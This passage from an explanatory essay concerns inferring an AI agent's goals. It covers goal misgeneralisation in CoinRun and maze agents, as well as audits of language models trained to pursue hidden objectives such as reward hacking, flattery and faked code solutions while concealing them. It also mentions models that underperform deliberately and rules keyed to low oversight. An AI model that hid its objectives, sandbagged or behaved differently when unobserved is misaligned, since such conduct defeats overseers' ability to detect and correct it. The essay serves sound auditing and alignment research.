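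It is hard to tell from the agent's score which kind of failure this is. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent could have been seeking coins clumsily, but an agent that ignores coins also runs into many of them on its way. The small difference between the two scores may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

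In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

Even "go to the end of the level" was not quite the agent's goal. The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimate was highest next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and moved right through it every time. The agent had been rewarded for getting the coin, but an investigator would conclude from the critic that the goal was to touch the wall, and from the agent's behavior that it was to move right.

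Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to distinguish the two kinds of failure. It compares the probability of the behaviour if the agent is pursuing some goal with its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary policy with no goal. They calculated both probabilities for a small grid in which any accessible square could be the goal. The table gives their negative logarithms, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

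| Behaviour after the change | Pursuing some goal | Arbitrary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 |
| Knows one route and gets lost elsewhere | 72 | 69 |

The test correctly classifies the agent in the second row as goal-directed, and the same calculation can then rank its possible goals. The third row shows that an agent can be too clumsy for its behaviour to reveal any goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where it is also hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible.

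### Where the intention has to come from

Suppose an agent turns towards the coin wherever the coin is, but falls into half of the pits on the way. Its turns depend on the coin's position and its falls do not, so a natural explanation is that it wants the coin but jumps badly. As the theorem about planners and rewards implies, this explanation still assumes that the falls are mistakes. Under that assumption, removing the mistakes recovers the intended goal.

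The same procedure fails on the agent that runs to the right, because it makes few mistakes by the standard of its own goal. Observing it longer or training it to play better would only make "move right" a more convincing answer. The intended goal has to come from the reward code, the instructions or the designers.

In CoinRun, the reward code is enough to identify the intended goal, but in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments it was not. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. The reward code specifies a yellow line, and the new maze has none, so only the designers could say whether they cared about the colour or the shape.

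### The maze network that tracked the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks, which had 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

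The network's choice was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursued different goals in different circumstances. Being close to the cheese made the network more likely to pursue it.

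They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 × 16. By comparing mazes that differed only in where the cheese was, they found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's position. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' values with values from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network mainly through the position of the cheese, though not entirely.

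Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze instead of the cheese. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

In this case the network contained the intended goal, although its behavior often didn't reflect it. But Mini and colleagues knew that they were looking for cheese, and they located the mechanism for only one of the two goals. Someone who didn't know that cheese was the intended goal might have found both "cheese" and "corner" in the network and been unable to tell from the network which one the trainer had wanted.

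### Audits for hidden objectives

Language models can pursue far more goals than a maze network can, so finding the right candidate is harder. Marks and colleagues tested whether people could do it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in ways its trainers would not want, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. It contrasts this with a 2025 study in which investigators who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

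People can't play the same game twice, so later work replaced them with AI agents. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective of Marks and colleagues' model in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, but running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to success. In one run, an agent saw signs in an interpretability tool's output that the model might recommend bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to the model. The developers had used this game while improving the agents, so the success rates may be optimistic.

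In these games, the training data taught the model the hidden objective, so the investigators are looking for a goal that the model learned well. They don't have to infer a different goal that the trainers intended but failed to teach. Success therefore shows that investigators can sometimes identify the goal a model acquired, which may be a proxy for the intended one.

AuditBench extends the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could make ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. The table gives some of its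 average success rates.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal values meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

How the model had learned its behaviour affected the success rate at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. Text continuation worked in more than 80% of attempts on document-trained models but was much less useful on the others. It probably works partly by making a model reproduce its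 training documents, which is closer to finding the training data than to inferring a goal from behaviour.

Some investigations failed even though a tool had found good evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, one tool identified internal features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. As with Casper's number-pair puzzle, checking the right hypothesis was much easier than thinking of it.

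Newer methods have achieved higher success rates on parts of AuditBench. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a better way of changing a model's activations to make it honest. It found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in document-trained models with this tool, compared with 42% to 44% without it. The approach's poor result in the table was therefore partly due to how Sheshadri and colleagues implemented it. In November, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reported success on all seven models it tested. It had first screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly showed their behaviour when prompted to, so the result is weak evidence about subtler behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on implanted behaviours can vary a lot with the training method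 and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

Inspecting a model's internals can also appear to succeed when the answer really came from asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. A rule might depend on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. They trained some models to explain the true rule, some to give no explanation and some to cite a false rule based on different facts. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

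Asking the model for explanations worked at least as well as any tool for examining its internals when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the answer improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. The rules tested used at most four of ten facts, so they were much simpler than most goals.

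### What a capable agent reveals about its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent's behaviour can reveal how its environment works, and that this recovery approaches exactness as training improves. The agent receives a goal as an input and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem limits the agent's regret by assuming that, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

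Let *P* be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. An investigator who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The investigator has the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. The goals could be to open it at most 30 times in 100 pulls or to open it more than 30 times. A capable agent picks whichever is more likely. The investigator can estimate how often the lever works by varying the threshold of 30 and noting where the agent's choice switches.

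If *P* is one half and the agent's failure rate *δ* is 10%, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.0075 for goals with 10,001. An imperfect agent can therefore still reveal its environment very accurately if it can handle long goals. For agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy reveals nothing about these probabilities.

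The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change. In practice, a weaker competence assumption was enough. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

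In the method of Richens and colleagues, the investigator supplies the agent's goals, so the method does not recover them. They point out that inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, inferring the goal from a known environment and policy. Their theorem also assumes a limit on the agent's regret, which rules out goal misgeneralisation. An agent that runs to the end wall when told to get the coin would violate this limit, and the investigator would draw the wrong conclusions from its choices.

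### When training fits two goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether feedback can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including about things its developers can't check. In one example, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's marks on its answers. If the engineer marks every training example correctly, the rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward. The two rules differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

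Their general result concerns any two goals that have the same best policies throughout training but lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. If a training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it might produce one that pursues the wrong goal. This follows almost directly from the assumptions and doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It does show that even with perfect feedback, something else has to favour the intended goal.

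They also prove, more worryingly, that if the engineer's training mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of giving its own. For example, if the engineer always passes code that fails only on empty lists, the agent gets the most reward by passing it too. The target rule then differs from the intended one, and a perfect analysis of the agent would recover a rule that includes the engineer's blind spots.

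These results assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of them, and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. Friedl and colleagues expect real systems to be harder to deal with, because an advanced system may use concepts that have no counterpart in the developers' questions.

### Which goal an agent acquires

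Real training methods favour some goals over others, and experiments can show which. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. If only 1% of mazes have the cheese away from the corner and the best possible score is 1, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score could therefore produce such an agent.

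In two of the three simulated environments, standard training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with *minimax regret* training, in which an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese far from the corner. They proved that an agent within *ε* of the best achievable worst-case regret also comes within *ε* of the best score on any mixture of the available levels. In practice, the adversary has to find the rare levels. All versions of the method taught the mouse to find the cheese when 1% of mazes distinguished the goals. The best version worked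 in all three environments even when only 0.001% of levels did, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible score. When one version had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than standard training in the most complex environment.

The method also needs a reward function that is correct in the rare levels. If it is, the goal of an agent trained this way is much better evidence of what the reward function rewards than a normally trained agent's goal.

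Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training on a series of goals affects what an agent later pursues. They trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes, with either one goal or two in succession. They then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 different pairings. This experiment measured how an agent generalises a goal, whereas Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe measured how a model generalises from new examples.

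The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairings not used to calculate the scores, although training had not required this consistency. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. For instance, if the goals in both stages were red, the agent valued red more and learned to value the second goal's shape less than it otherwise would have.

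Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

Such regularities may not hold outside the setting where researchers measured them. Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so it followed colour rather than shape. Both studies trained agents on images of mazes with the same learning algorithm, so the result may depend on the particular shapes and colours, or on details of the networks.

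### Reasoning back from the acquired goal

Brown and Young's model works forwards, from training to preferences. An investigator who trusts such a model could try to use it backwards with Bayes' rule. For two possible reward functions *A* and *B*,

P(*A* given the agent) / P(*B* given the agent) = [P(the agent given *A*) / P(the agent given *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)].

The first ratio on the right depends on the learner's inductive bias, and the second on what the investigator believed beforehand. For example, if an agent strongly prefers crosses and slightly prefers red things, and is known to learn shape more readily than colour, the investigator could reasonably infer that the reward was for red crosses rather than crosses of any colour.

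This works less well when a feature barely affects what the agent learns. Black was the weakest feature in Brown and Young's experiments, so an agent trained to find black crosses might value crosses almost regardless of colour. It would then be hard to distinguish from an agent trained on crosses of various colours. The investigator most needs to recover the part of the goal that the agent failed to learn, but there is the least evidence for that part.

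In the original CoinRun experiment, reasoning backwards can't work. The coin was always at the end of the level, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end would have come at practically the same moments, and training would have produced the same agent under either. The first ratio is therefore 1, and even perfect knowledge of the learner's inductive bias wouldn't change the investigator's initial beliefs. Those beliefs may still be good, because people who see a coin in a video game usually guess that the player should collect it.

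The maze network is a more promising case. Its cheese moved around within the 5 × 5 squares during training, so a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the exact corner would not always have coincided. A network rewarded only for reaching the corner would probably not have developed 11 channels that track the cheese. Those channels are therefore evidence that the reward was for cheese, even in mazes where the network ignores it. An investigator with the training environment could measure the strength of this evidence by training new networks with each reward and checking how often cheese-tracking channels appear.
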